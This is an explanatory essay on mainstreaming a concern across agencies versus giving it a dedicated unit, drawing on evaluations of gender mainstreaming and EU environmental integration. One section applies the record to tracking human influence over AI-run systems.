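# Mainstreaming a concern across agencies or giving it a dedicated unit, and what the record implies for tracking human influence over AI-run systems

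## What is the choice between mainstreaming a concern and giving it a unit of its own?

Governments divide their work among departments for jobs such as roads, hospitals, farming and defence. A cross-cutting concern is one that arises in the work of many agencies and is the core mission of none. The effects of policy on women and on the environment, for example, come up in almost every department. A government can mainstream such a concern, which means making it part of every agency's ordinary work instead of leaving it to specialists. Or it can set up a dedicated unit, which is an office, agency or commission whose main task is that concern. Governments have tried both approaches for gender equality and environmental protection, and evaluators have studied the results repeatedly since the 1990s. Their findings now bear on a newer concern, which is how much influence people keep over economic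 and political processes that AI runs.

### One transport budget, three arrangements

A city's spending on roads, buses and pavements can favour one sex even when it looks neutral, because men and women travel differently. Ng and Acker (2018), in *Understanding Urban Travel Behaviour by Gender*, studied eight cities from Auckland to Manila and described women as more likely to have short commutes, to chain several trips together and to travel outside the rush hour. A budget that favours the morning drive to work will therefore tend to favour men, whether or not anyone intended it.

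Snow clearing in Stockholm is a small example of this. Until 2015 the city cleared its roads and highways first. But men dominate Sweden's roads, while women tend to walk, cycle or take public transport, as Niranjan (2018) reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle in *What is gender budgeting and how can it help equality?*. According to the City of Toronto's *Stockholm's Gender-Based Snow Clearing Analysis*, three times as many people in Sweden are injured walking in icy conditions as driving in them, most of the injured are women, and hospital care and lost productivity from such accidents cost four times as much as winter road maintenance. Stockholm began clearing pavements, cycle paths, bus stops and the walkways to daycare centres first. The city's vice-mayor for transport told Deutsche Welle that injuries fell where pedestrians came first, though he was assessing his own policy.

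Under mainstreaming, the planners who write the ploughing schedule ought to have noticed the problem. They would routinely ask who walks and who drives, and nobody outside the transport department would need to be involved. Sweden's national government has formally worked this way. According to the OECD's *Joining Forces for Gender Equality*, which draws on a 2021 survey of transport ministries, the Swedish Ministry of Infrastructure had a duty to bring a gender perspective into all its decisions for the period 2021–25. The advantage of this approach is that the person asking the question can also change the plan. However, that person also has to keep a road network open and may not know how to answer. *Why gender equality is missing from transport planning* (2023), published by Sweden's transport research institute, VTI, draws on interviews in which people attributed the neglect to a lack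 of knowledge, good examples and funding, and above all to a lack of legislation. VTI cautions that these are individual experiences, which do not generalise to whole organisations.

An agency that mainstreams a concern often names a focal point, a staff member in an ordinary department who is responsible for it, frequently on top of other duties. In the transport department, this might be a traffic engineer who spends part of the week on equality.

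A dedicated unit would approach the same budget from outside the planning team. Its staff know the subject and nobody expects them to drop it when the roads need money. They can argue for pavements, or pay for better lighting at bus stops if they have funds. But they do not write the ploughing schedule. How much this matters depends on where the unit sits:

- An office inside a department is close to the decisions. Transport Canada has a centre that guides and reviews the gender analysis behind the department's Cabinet documents, funding submissions and budget proposals. Such an office usually answers to the same chiefs as the people whose work it reviews.
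- A unit at the centre of government can reach every department, though it sees each one from further off. At the time of the OECD's survey, Britain's Government Equalities Office supported a Minister for Women and Equalities and worked with the Department for Transport among others.
- An independent body that only observes and reports has no part in drafting, funding or approving anything. It publishes what it finds. The nearest familiar thing is a national statistics office, except that a statistics office covers every subject and a dedicated observer would have one.

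In a combined arrangement, every agency remains responsible for the concern, and a central body supports, checks or reports on their work. The transport planners would still have to examine their own budget. The central body might train them, send back a poor analysis, or tell parliament that no analysis exists. An office that can provide training may have no means of doing the other two. Transport Canada's centre follows the combined pattern within a single department, reviewing analysis that others carry out.

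### How mainstreaming began

Mainstreaming started as a remedy for what had gone wrong with dedicated units. In the early 1970s the feminist movement and the economist Ester Boserup's research on women's farm work drew attention to how far development aid had ignored women. In response, donors such as the World Bank and USAID, the American aid agency, set up "women in development" offices. *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd, 2011), a synthesis of evaluations for the African Development Bank, quotes Kathleen Staudt's 1981 account of the USAID office. The office had a mandate to integrate women across the agency's work, but its programme budget had never exceeded one million dollars a year. Its position in the structure confined it to an "exhorter role", with no technical help or project money to offer. It relied for information on field missions that resisted it and for which,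 in Staudt's words, "paper compliance is a developed art".

The office was weak, but the donors' approach was also at fault. Donors treated women as a neglected economic resource and added women's projects to programmes without otherwise changing them. Risby and Todd report that most of the income-generating projects were ineffective, and that projects bringing women new production technology often added to their workload. A better-funded office running the same projects might have done little better. By the mid-1980s critics had moved to an approach they called "gender and development", which looked at power relations between men and women.

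The word "mainstreaming" came from education, where it meant teaching disabled children in ordinary classes. It entered gender policy at the United Nations women's conference in Nairobi in 1985 and became the central strategy at the next one, in Beijing in 1995. By then almost every UN member state had some national office for women. The *Draft Platform for Action*, in the copy held by IISD, a research institute that reports on international negotiations, described these offices as "uneven in their effectiveness" and often marginal within government. The final Platform, as quoted by the United Nations, responded by calling on governments to promote a gender perspective in all policies and programmes, so that they would analyse the effects on women and men before making any decision.

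Two years later the UN Economic and Social Council's *Agreed conclusions 1997/2* (1997) supplied the standard definition of mainstreaming as "the process of assessing the implications for women and men of any planned action", in all areas and at all levels, with equality as the ultimate goal. The Council added that mainstreaming does not replace gender units or focal points, and it listed their duties, from advising staff to helping with monitoring. A United Nations text from the Beijing conference had likewise described the national office for women as the central coordinating unit inside government, whose main task was to support mainstreaming everywhere else. On paper, then, the policy combined mainstreaming with dedicated units from the start, and a ministry that closed its women's office in the name of mainstreaming was going against the Council's terms. Evaluators' reports on what agencies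 did in practice are mostly critical.

Environmental policy took a similar path. The best-known case for mainstreaming environmental concerns is *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of the World Commission on Environment and Development, usually called the Brundtland report after the commission's chair, Gro Harlem Brundtland. Industrial countries had responded to the pollution of the 1950s and 1960s by creating environment agencies staffed mainly by scientists. The Commission credited these agencies with real gains in monitoring, research and public awareness. But their mandates confined them almost entirely to effects, while the ministries for energy, farming, trade and finance controlled the causes. Environment officials usually learned of a damaging policy "long after the effective decisions have been taken", and most would have lacked the authority to do much about it even if they had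 known earlier. The Commission wanted environmental protection written into the mandate of every agency. Like the Economic and Social Council ten years later, it also wanted to keep the specialists and even strengthen them.

In Europe the idea is older than the Brundtland report. The Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012) finds a hint of it in the European Community's first environmental action programme (1973) and an explicit version in a 1980 Commission paper. It became known as environmental policy integration, the principle that governments should build environmental goals into all other policies, such as those on farming, transport and energy. The Single European Act (1986) gave it legal force, the Maastricht Treaty (1992) strengthened it, and the Amsterdam Treaty (1997) moved it to the front of the Treaty and tied it to sustainable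 development.

The European Commission's system, set up in 1993, also combined the two approaches. It had a new integration unit in the environment directorate, "correspondents" (focal points) in each of the other directorates, environmental appraisal of important proposals, and a yearly evaluation of each directorate's environmental performance. From 1998 the Cardiff process extended the effort to the Council, where ministers for farming, transport, energy and other fields had to write their own integration strategies.

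### Acting on a concern and tracking it

Acting on a concern and tracking it are different jobs, though the documents in this history often assign them together. Acting on a concern means changing what government does, such as clearing snow from pavements before roads or moving money from a road to a bus route. Tracking it means regularly finding out how things stand and reporting the results, such as how many women broke a wrist on the ice this winter and whether that is fewer than last year.

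The same body can act on a concern and track it, but the two jobs can also be split. A transport department can act while a statistics office counts, much as already happens with transport data. In the survey that the OECD reports, national statistics offices were the most important collectors of figures broken down by sex, followed by transport ministries. USAID had a version of the opposite split, in which the women's office pressed for action and the field missions supplied the information. Staudt's complaint about the missions is largely about tracking, because the people who sent in the data were also the people it reflected on.

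Tracking can also cover either an agency's conduct, such as whether planners carried out the analysis, or the state of the world, such as whether fewer women are getting hurt. A department can complete every checklist while people keep getting hurt. The Brundtland commission wanted to track the state of the world when it asked for an annual report and audit on changes in environmental quality, to accompany the government's budget. The Economic and Social Council mainly asked gender units to help monitor progress in mainstreaming itself, which is closer to tracking conduct.

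At Beijing the two jobs became mixed. In the United Nations text of the Platform, governments undertook to mainstream gender in "the monitoring and evaluation of all policies and programmes", which made tracking part of every agency's work. In IISD's *Draft Platform for Action*, the central office for women was also to analyse policy, advocate, coordinate, train staff and monitor. A further task, reporting regularly to the legislature and the Cabinet, was still in square brackets, which in such drafts usually means that delegates have not agreed on the wording. An office with all these duties needs the goodwill of the departments it advises, and that gives it a reason to report on them gently.

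The distinction between acting on a concern and tracking it matters because acting depends more on other people. Only the transport department can rewrite the transport budget, so acting requires its cooperation, but an outsider with access to the records can count injuries. Evidence that agencies neglect to act on a shared concern therefore does not show that they would neglect to track it, and a unit that failed to change any budget might still have kept a good count. If nobody yet measures a concern well, how to track it should be settled first.

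### Human influence over AI-run systems

One such concern is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over people's work in them. Human influence here means the degree to which people can still shape, contest and change what an institution or system does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people steer large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need their labour and thought. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep their support, and soldiers or officials can refuse an order. If AI does the work, this second kind of influence fades and the first weakens with it. A firm may hand decisions to AI because its competitors have, or a ministry may automate its casework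 to save money. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and the loss of influence doesn't require any machine to rebel.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not claim to have measured the loss of human influence. One objection is that a healthy institution would correct a failing one. If AI took people's jobs, for instance, the state would redistribute income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would only shift the burden. A government that supports its citizens out of AI profits no longer needs their taxes and gains new power over them. Whether law and elections could limit that power is open to dispute. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their first requests include indicators of human influence in the economy, culture and politics, and of how a loss in one spreads to the others.

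They do not name a body to do the measuring, and no existing department is an obvious choice. An AI-run system is an economic, administrative or political process in which AI makes or carries out decisions that people used to make. Such a system could be in a tax office, a bank, a court or a newsroom. A labour ministry would see what happens to wages, a financial regulator what happens to lending, and a parliament how much of its legislation AI now drafts, but none of them has human influence as its core mission. Unless someone assigns the tracking, each agency will track its own part or nobody will, and a later government will have no early figures to compare with its own. If each agency tracked its own part, a ministry that had automated its casework would be reporting on how much say people still had in it, much as USAID's field missions once reported on their own treatment of women.

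## What did evaluations of gender mainstreaming find?

Evaluators have mostly found that agencies adopted gender mainstreaming as a policy and then carried out little of it. They reported this of aid agencies in the 1990s and 2000s and of the European Commission in the 2010s. Specialists call this pattern "policy evaporation", because the commitment in the written strategy gets lost on its way to budgets, projects and results. By 2024 and 2025 the big development banks had much more institutional structure in place for mainstreaming, and their evaluators were asking how much it achieved. Evaluators could say far less about whether women's lives had improved, because agencies seldom collected the data to show it.

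### Twenty-six evaluations of aid agencies

The broadest survey is the 2011 synthesis for the African Development Bank. Risby and Todd gathered about 100 evaluations and kept the 26 that covered women or gender across a whole agency or field of work between 1990 and 2010. They left out evaluations of single projects and managers' reviews of their own work. The 26 came from 18 organisations, among them the World Bank, UNICEF and the aid agencies of Britain, Canada, Norway and Sweden. None came from the African Development Bank, because it had never commissioned an evaluation of gender.

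Early in the work, the reviewers listed what mainstreaming would need to succeed: effective leaders, enough money and staff, suitable procedures, and a system of incentives and accountability. They then searched each report for evidence on these points. Evaluators discussed leadership in all 26 reports and incentives in 20. In 22 reports, they judged that agencies did too little gender analysis to affect their projects, and in 16 they blamed competing priorities for senior leaders' loss of interest.

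These counts show how often evaluators raised a cause, not how much damage it did, and Risby and Todd were looking for these causes in particular. The unanimous verdict on leadership is less informative than it seems, because no evaluation defined the word and evaluators used it for anything from "vision" to staff budgets. It is also an explanation that fits any lapsed policy, since someone can always say that the managers did not care enough.

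The individual cases are more persuasive. Senior managers' interest rose in the years around the 1995 Beijing conference and had waned by the end of the decade. Norway's aid agency made gender equality one of its priorities in 1997, but by the mid-2000s the UN's Millennium Development Goals, corruption, HIV and the environment had replaced it. Evaluators concluded that the action plan that followed the 1997 strategy had "died a quiet death". They learned about the plan from a former gender adviser and could not find it in the agency's archive.

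Other agencies kept their policies and produced manuals, checklists and training courses, which staff mostly ignored. Evaluators called the British aid department's gender manual "an excellent resource document", but the staff they interviewed did not know it well or have easy access to it. In the three country offices they studied, nobody could remember any gender training. Canada's aid agency required gender analysis in all its work, but its evaluators found none in 23 per cent of projects and inadequate analysis in another 67 per cent. Dutch officials had to screen each project for its fit with several policies, including women's interests. Most regarded the test as "an administrative ritual", and attention to women tended to disappear once the project had passed.

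Staff had little reason to change how they worked. At UNICEF, evaluators interviewed 94 people who were not gender focal points, and two had gender equality among their main assignments. At the World Food Programme, staff used stock phrases from the gender policy throughout their performance reports, so the evaluators could not tell who had learned what.

Repeated criticism changed little, at least at the World Bank. In 1995 its evaluators complained that nobody followed up gender training and that staff had no incentive to use it. In 2005 they found that the Bank did not require a review of how a project handled gender at any stage of its work, although its safeguard policies did require reviews. In 2010 they found that the Bank had never put into practice the elaborate accountability system it designed in its 2001 gender strategy.

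The Bank's staffing suggests that gender was a lower priority than the environment. In May 2009 it had 267 staff formally assigned to the environment and 16 to gender. Both concerns cut across the Bank's work, so the gap doesn't simply reflect the difference between a core mission and a side issue. The 16 understates the effort, because many people worked on gender under other job titles. A rough internal estimate for 2006 put the total at about 64 full-time staff, still only about a quarter of the environmental figure.

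### Poor records

According to Risby and Todd, agencies that failed to act on gender equality rarely kept good records of it either. The form on which Asian Development Bank staff reported a project's progress had no section for gender, so progress or the lack of it was, in the evaluators' words, "simply not recorded". Norway's aid agency reviewed 63 evaluations of its own work and found that 38 did not mention gender. Of the 24 that dealt with gender-related issues, only 12 contained information about women's needs and interests. The reviewers did not think anyone had left the subject out on purpose. Project designers had not built it in, which made it easy to overlook afterwards, and evaluators had long lists of other things to check.

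Spending was just as hard to track. Many agencies had no budget line for gender and could not say what they spent. Britain's aid department did mark its projects by how far they aimed at gender equality, but the marks recorded the designers' intentions, and country offices applied them differently. Budget support for Uganda got the highest mark, for example, while budget support for Ethiopia got a lower one. Over 80 per cent of the department's spending on budget support had no mark.

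Risby and Todd describe a vicious circle in which staff see no results from work on gender, because nobody has recorded any, and so put less into it, leaving even less to record. The poor records also limited their own synthesis, because they had planned to document results but found too few and studied how agencies were organised instead. Their synthesis is therefore strong evidence about what agencies did but weak evidence about what happened to women. ECG, a group of development banks' evaluation offices, has pointed out that agencies are also hard to compare because evaluators have differed over what gender equality means, how to bring it about and how to measure progress towards it.

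### The European Union's budget

Aid agencies could be a special case, since they work through foreign governments that may not share their aims. The European Commission has a treaty obligation to promote equality between women and men in everything it does, and it formally committed itself to mainstreaming in 1996. The European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021) concluded that the Commission had not lived up to that commitment. The audit covered 2014 to early 2021 and examined the Commission's organisation, its budget procedures and five funding programmes that made up two thirds of the seven-year budget.

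Gender was largely missing from the Commission's planning. The Commission writes an impact assessment before it proposes an important law or programme, and an internal board checks the assessment's quality. Only six of the 129 assessments that the board checked in 2017 and 2018 mentioned gender equality at all, though some of the others may have concerned matters where it hardly arises. In its guidelines, the Commission asked officials to consider gender where this was "proportionate". The auditors read the assessments for the spending programmes in their sample and found one limited gender analysis and one short description of women in rural areas. Officials left gender out of the others without explaining why an analysis would have been disproportionate.

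Gender equality was also largely missing from the EU budget's measures of success. In 2020 the budget documents listed more than 1,000 indicators for 58 programmes. Only 29 of them, from five programmes, concerned gender equality, and the Commission's proposals for the next seven-year budget kept ten of those. The number of programme statements with a section on gender mainstreaming did rise, from 20 of 58 in 2016 to 34 in 2020. But only ten of the 34 estimated how much money went to gender equality, and departments had used different methods, so nobody could add the figures up.

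The Commission could track money across departments. It had a common method for tracking climate spending and a target of spending 20 per cent of the budget on climate change. The auditors had warned that the climate figures risked being too high, but the method did produce a total.

Data was also generally available. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, breaks down about two thirds of its social policy datasets by sex, but the auditors found little sign that the Commission used them systematically. The Commission described the gender balance in its Erasmus+ student exchange programme as "excellent" without giving figures. Its own 2019 study had found a significant gap, with more women than men taking part, and in IT there were about two and a half times as many men as women. In these cases the data existed, but the officials responsible for the policy made little use of it.

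The Commission could also have used the European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU body set up for this purpose. In 2019 the institute produced a toolkit for the EU's regional and social funds, including a system for tracking the money that went to gender equality, which several member states had tested. The Commission welcomed the toolkit but strongly advised the institute not to publish the tracking system with it. The Commission had meanwhile set up its own group to work on tracking, without the institute. In November 2020 it agreed with the Parliament and the Council to develop a tracking method and try it on some programmes by January 2023.

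Inside the Commission, a group of representatives from the departments, led by the justice department, was in charge of steering and monitoring gender mainstreaming. The European Court of Auditors found that the group lacked the authority to do this effectively, and few of its members were formally responsible for gender equality in their own departments. The group was supposed to consider publishing a report on mainstreaming in 2017, but no report appeared. The justice department was meant to write internal reports on the strategy's progress, but instead it compiled tables of information without checking them.

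Only the justice and development departments had a unit for gender equality. The development department was also the exception in setting objectives for gender across its policy area. It is tempting to credit the unit, but there are several reasons not to:

- The justice department had a unit as well, and its plans for 2016 to 2020 contained no objective on mainstreaming. It had set itself such an objective earlier, and it kept the unit after dropping the objective.
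- The development department had other things in its favour, including a commissioner whose mandate covered gender mainstreaming and an action plan for the EU's external relations. A department that already cares about a subject is also more likely to give it a unit.
- Development aid lay outside the scope of the audit, so the auditors did not test whether the objectives changed how the department spent its money.

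The Commission that took office in 2019 appointed a commissioner for equality and created a task force, run by its central secretariat, to build equality into all policies. The task force covers race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation as well as sex. It issued its first guidance in February 2021, too late for the auditors to judge its effects. They noted that the budget department had no comparable role, although it was best placed to bring gender into the budget.

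### The United Nations and the development banks

The UN had done the most to spread mainstreaming, and its own inspectors reached a similar verdict. *Thematic evaluation of gender mainstreaming in the United Nations Secretariat* (2010), by the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services, appeared nearly 15 years after the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. The Office concluded that every Secretariat programme had responded to the resolution, but that they had carried it out unevenly and it was unclear what they had contributed to gender equality. In 2023 the Office published *Synthesis Review on Advancing Gender Equality in the United Nations Secretariat*, which was intended more for shared learning than as an inspection and was meant to pass on "trends and insights" to senior leaders and programme managers. The Office's record of the review lists no important or critical recommendations.

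Evaluators at the development banks have gone into more detail. The EBRD's *Evaluation insights on International Financial Institutions’ support to gender mainstreaming* (2025), from the evaluation department of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, updates a 2021 review of 12 evaluations. It adds the findings of four new ones, published between April 2024 and April 2025. Many of the complaints are familiar:

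- At the EBRD itself, evaluators found a strong commitment on paper that the bank often failed to carry out, and they warned against relying too much on a small team of experts.
- The Asian Development Bank had no mandatory training, and its staff did not share an understanding of what gender equality involved, so they applied the policy inconsistently.
- The European Investment Bank had scattered its effort across many sectors and themes.
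- At the World Bank, half of the projects devoted to gender were pilots that others might later copy, but only 22 per cent included a strategy for expanding them.

The World Bank's evaluators also reported that its country managers, who were supposed to coordinate and track the work, were not formally accountable for it. Earlier evaluators had complained of a lack of accountability in 1995, 2005 and 2010.

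But the banks were now considering gender when they designed projects. Since 2017 the World Bank has given a "gender tag" to each project whose documents identify a gap between men and women, propose action to close it and include an indicator to measure progress. It then set a target that at least 55 per cent of operations in its fund for the poorest countries should qualify. The Center for Global Development's *Gender and Development*, a set of written answers from evaluators at four development institutions, reports that the criteria became looser over time and that by 2024 nearly all World Bank projects had the tag. A project that tried to change relations between men and women got the same tag as one that merely served some women. The Bank has since revised the tag to distinguish between the two.

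This is a large change from 2010, when the World Bank's evaluators found that 53 of 307 loans supporting policy reforms, or 17 per cent, contained at least one measure concerning women or gender. The figures cover different kinds of lending and use different tests, so they do not give a rate of progress. They do suggest that nearly every project document now mentions gender, but that it has become less certain what a mention means. An agency that grades its own projects against a target can meet the target by grading more leniently, though the evaluators do not say that anyone at the Bank did so deliberately. Evaluators at the European Investment Bank likewise warned that counting tags encourages staff to tick boxes. They advised keeping the tag only as a starting point, with better quality control.

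### Where mainstreaming worked

Agencies did best in education and health. The World Bank's evaluators found that loans that took account of gender helped deliver results in education and social protection in Bangladesh, Benin, Ghana, Peru and Turkey, but they found lasting results less often elsewhere. Risby and Todd explain that officials can easily see why girls' schooling or maternal health matters to women, governments already want to improve them, and the effects are easy to count.

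Mainstreaming was not responsible for all of these gains, because donors had already had some success in education and health under the older "women in development" approach. The results were also mostly counts of the women and girls who benefited, with little on the relations between men and women that mainstreaming was supposed to change. The experience gained in education and health rarely spread to other fields. In Kenya, trainers on a Swedish-funded programme told evaluators that district engineers, all of them men, often found the sessions on gender "a real eye-opener". But they thought it unrealistic to expect the engineers to promote gender equality, because the engineers would be assessed on the quality of the roads under their performance contracts.

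A second kind of success came from gender action plans, which set out what a project or agency will do about gender and who will do it. They worked better where staff had to use them. Australia's aid agency introduced its first plan in 2001, and staff used it unevenly. In 2008 the agency issued a new plan with compulsory monitoring and annual reviews, made senior and middle managers directly responsible for the work, and raised the number of gender specialists from one to six. Risby and Todd found no other agency that had linked its plans to accountability so clearly. The system was new when they wrote, however, and the agency expected to keep relying on records of inputs and procedures in the short term to show its effects. At the Asian Development Bank, where projects have their own action plans, about two thirds of a group of rated projects delivered their gender results, according to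 the EBRD.

The European Court of Auditors found that detailed legal duties also helped. The regulation for the structural and investment funds, which handle over half of EU spending, required governments to promote equality at every stage of a programme and named the tools they should use. The Court reviewed 12 programmes under these rules in Spain and Romania, and all contained a gender analysis. For one urban development programme, the Spanish authorities had an expert body score each proposal on how well it dealt with gender, and they used the score in choosing between applicants. Romania gave extra points to some proposals that included measures against sex discrimination.

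The largest EU programme, direct payments to farmers, had no such rules. It cost more than €300 billion over the seven years, and the Commission did not know what share went to women. In Sweden, which did have figures, women made up 16 per cent of applicants in 2019 and received 7 per cent of the money. Swedish officials said they could not use the budget to correct this, because the regulation did not require it and they only carried out the policy.

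Differences in the law explain only part of the contrast. Direct payments depend on how much land a farmer has, so national governments have little to decide, whereas officials can choose which projects the structural funds pay for. The Spanish and Romanian authorities also met their legal duties more often when preparing programmes than when running or monitoring them. Their annual reports described what they had done for equality but gave no information on results.

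Some of the newer evidence supports involving specialists. In the Center for Global Development's collection, evaluators at the European Investment Bank reported that projects achieved more for women when gender specialists worked on them early and directly than when staff relied on tags and checklists. However, specialists were scarce and may have been assigned to projects that were already promising. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions, compared 29 completed projects. It found that the highly rated ones had a gender strategy from the design stage, rural finance activities with explicit equality aims, and a partner besides the ministry of agriculture. The Fund had also paid more than half of their cost. A comparison of 29 projects cannot show that these features caused the good ratings, but each one gave somebody a definite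 task or more say in how the project ran.

Gender training could work if an agency put effort into it. In 2000 the European Commission ran a five-day residential course in Madagascar for the managers of its programmes there. It studied their needs beforehand, adapted the materials to their work, and held follow-up training two years later. Evaluators thought the effort was worthwhile, and contrasted the course with the Commission's usual ones, which used ready-made materials for groups with little in common.

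### Did the idea fail, or did nobody carry it out?

Defenders of mainstreaming can reply that nobody has properly tried it, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Risby and Todd almost never found the leadership, staff, money and accountability that mainstreaming was supposed to have. For four years the European Commission had no binding gender strategy, only a working document that replaced the previous one. Agencies that gave people clear duties and the means to perform them usually did better than those that just circulated a manual. Agencies also measured so few results that their evaluators could not have shown that mainstreaming fails where people carry it out.

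After a critical evaluation in 2005, UNDP, the UN's development agency, put in place the tracking, strategy and leadership that the evaluators had found missing. Reviewers later judged that it had become a "gender aware" organisation, though its country offices still had problems. Awareness among staff does not mean that women benefited, but the changes show that criticism can lead an agency to act, which the World Bank's record might cast doubt on.

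The defence has a weakness, however, because bad luck or a few poor managers can't easily explain why very different organisations neglected the policy in much the same ways for over 20 years. If mainstreaming lasts only while senior managers keep pressing for it, governments should consider that feature of the method when choosing between methods, since agencies as they are will have to carry out whichever one they choose.

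Evaluators usually recommended systems to hold staff accountable for gender mainstreaming and reward those who did it well. Risby and Todd urge caution, calling the discussion of what such systems would achieve "almost entirely hypothetical" because no agency had a coherent one for evaluators to observe. Evaluators saw that accountability was missing and assumed that adding it would solve the problem. Australia's aid agency came closest to having such a system, but in 2011 it was too early to tell what difference it had made.

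The World Bank and the EU have provided some evidence since then. The World Bank's tag, a form of accountability, produced tagged projects but did not show which of them did much for women. The EU's legal duties led to better plans, but the annual reports that followed contained no results. Neither was the full system evaluators had in mind, with rewards for staff and checks throughout each project. But in both cases, officials did the part that was checked most closely, the paperwork at the start. An accountability system that stops at the approval stage will probably do little to improve what happens afterwards.

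On balance the evidence fits the second reading better. Agencies hardly carried out mainstreaming, and evaluators have not shown the idea to be mistaken. But "never properly tried" is a weaker defence than it sounds unless supporters of mainstreaming can say in advance what a proper trial would involve. Risby and Todd found no established figure even for what an agency needs to spend. Without a standard for a proper trial, a defender can explain away any disappointing result by saying that the agency should have done more. Nearly every donor adopted mainstreaming after Beijing, so evaluators also had few comparable agencies without it to measure the others against.

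Risby and Todd thought it might be time to try something else. One option was to concentrate on education and health, where work on gender was already established, and add other sectors in each country as opportunities arose. Another was to return openly to projects for women, with more attention to power than before. Either would be easier to carry out and measure than mainstreaming. But mainstreaming was meant to reach every department, including those where nobody had thought to ask about women, and under the first option some departments, such as a roads ministry, could wait a long time to be included.

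## What did evaluations of environmental policy integration find?

Evaluators of environmental policy integration found much the same gap between commitment and practice as evaluators of gender mainstreaming had. From 1998, European Union heads of government asked ministers in nine fields to write their own plans for protecting the environment, but the first plans contained little that was new. The EU later promised to spend a fifth of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. The European Commission reported that the EU had kept this promise, but auditors estimated that at least a third of the reported spending should not have been counted.

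### The Cardiff process, step by step

National ministers decide on EU policy in the Council, which meets in separate groups for farming, transport, energy and other fields. The Commission had run its own system for integrating environmental concerns since 1993, but the Council had no permanent equivalent. In *The effectiveness of EU Council integration strategies and options for carrying forward the 'Cardiff' process*, Fergusson, Coffey and colleagues (2001) identify this gap as a major reason for the Cardiff process.

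In December 1997, at Sweden's prompting, the heads of government asked the Commission to propose a strategy. The Commission suggested that ministers choose priority actions and ways of monitoring them, and that the heads of government review progress periodically. At their Cardiff summit in June 1998, the heads of government asked the transport, energy and agriculture ministers to begin. Six months later they added development, industry and the internal market. In June 1999 they added fisheries, economic and financial affairs, and general affairs, which covered trade and foreign policy.

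In December 1999 the heads of government told ministers to present complete strategies at the Göteborg summit in June 2001, start carrying them out at once and review them regularly. They gave very little guidance on what a strategy should contain, and no central body coordinated the work. The ministers whose policies put pressure on the environment therefore had to describe the damage themselves and decide what to do about it.

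### What the ministers produced

Fergusson and colleagues evaluated the results for the Institute for European Environmental Policy in March 2001, three months before the deadline. Britain's environment department paid for the study. They interviewed several dozen participants and observers and scored the latest document from each group of ministers on 15 points, such as whether it described the environmental problem, set a timetable or provided for monitoring. They called all nine documents "strategies" for convenience, although several were only progress reports and the general affairs ministers had not yet agreed on theirs.

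None of the nine was complete. None drew on scientific research to define the problem, and none set targets, although Finland had suggested targets when it chaired the Council. The European Environment Agency, the EU body that gathers environmental data, published reports on the state of the environment, but the ministers made very little use of them and did not ask the agency for new work. The descriptions of environmental problems were vague, and Fergusson and colleagues thought that in many cases this was because some governments were reluctant to be explicit about problems they had not solved.

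They also struggled to find any measure that had begun with the Cardiff process. The transport ministers listed many actions, but these were already under way or planned. The agriculture ministers relied heavily on an existing package of farm reforms, and the industry ministers promised only to prepare a full strategy by 2004. The agriculture, industry, fisheries and internal market documents had little or nothing on monitoring.

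Fergusson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the process was useful and should continue. They judged it partly effective if that meant ministers wrote strategies, but not if it meant farming or transport policy now took proper account of the environment. Environmental campaigners tended to apply the second test and called the process largely a failure. Officials in the ministries concerned said that attitudes had changed and that colleagues who had never dealt with environmental questions were now discussing them.

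Officials' reports that their own attitudes had changed are weak evidence, but almost everyone interviewed, including disappointed environment ministries, wanted the work to continue. The oldest strategies were less than two years old, so it was too soon to expect cleaner rivers or fewer lorries.

### How the process lost momentum

The strategies were still incomplete at the Göteborg deadline, and the heads of government asked ministers to finish them by March 2002. *The Future of the Cardiff process* (2003), a later study by the institute for the Danish environment ministry, found that the conclusions of five of the next six summits mentioned neither the process nor any of the strategies. The fisheries strategy was still unpublished. The heads of government had also told ministers at Göteborg to take account of the EU's new environmental programme and its strategy for sustainable development,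 but only one group of ministers had explicitly done so.

Much of the earlier progress had depended on which country chaired the Council, a job that rotates every six months. Between 1998 and 2001, several governments that cared about the environment held the chair, including those of Austria, Finland and Sweden. After their terms ended, little kept the work going.

By June 2004 all nine groups of ministers had adopted strategies, and the European Commission reviewed what they had carried out. Its report, *Integrating environmental considerations into other policy areas* (2004), describes "mixed results". It credits the process with helping to bring about improvements in some sectors, and cites the Commission's measures on renewable energy and the 2003 reform of farm policy. But several groups of ministers seemed to have regarded the process as a "pro forma exercise" imposed from above, and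 many treated it as a one-off. The energy ministers had promised a review every two years, but when the second one fell due in 2002, they adopted general conclusions on sustainable development instead.

The Commission also acknowledged that many of the EU's most significant steps had been responses to crises (overfishing, food scares and repeated disasters at sea) and had not come from the Cardiff strategies. This weakens its case for crediting the Cardiff process with farm reform, because food scares were the crisis it named in agriculture. The Commission was also not a neutral judge, since it had helped to design the process and most of its criticisms concerned the Council.

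It proposed to revive the process with a yearly stocktaking, common guidelines in 2005 and a clear signal from the heads of government. They had called for a stronger process in March 2003, so nobody had formally ended it. But the revival, like the original, depended on the continuing interest of national leaders, which had already lapsed once.

### Indicators, expert groups and specialist units

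The best product of these years was a set of transport indicators. The European Environment Agency developed the Transport and Environment Reporting Mechanism (TERM) with the Commission and the EU's statistical office. The developers started from policy questions, such as how transport was performing environmentally, then listed the ideal indicators for each question and worked out how far they could produce them. In some other fields, officials started from the statistics they already had. *The Future of the Cardiff process* described TERM as a good model for other sectors.

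The transport ministers repeatedly endorsed TERM. In December 2002 they referred favourably to its latest report and quoted its unwelcome conclusion that transport was becoming less sustainable. According to the Commission's stocktaking, greenhouse gas emissions from transport grew by 20 per cent between 1990 and 2000. So a specialist agency with their backing measured the trend well, but the ministers' policies had not reversed it. Good measurement did not guarantee that policymakers would use the results, either. The Commission's 2001 policy paper on transport mentioned TERM once, in a footnote.

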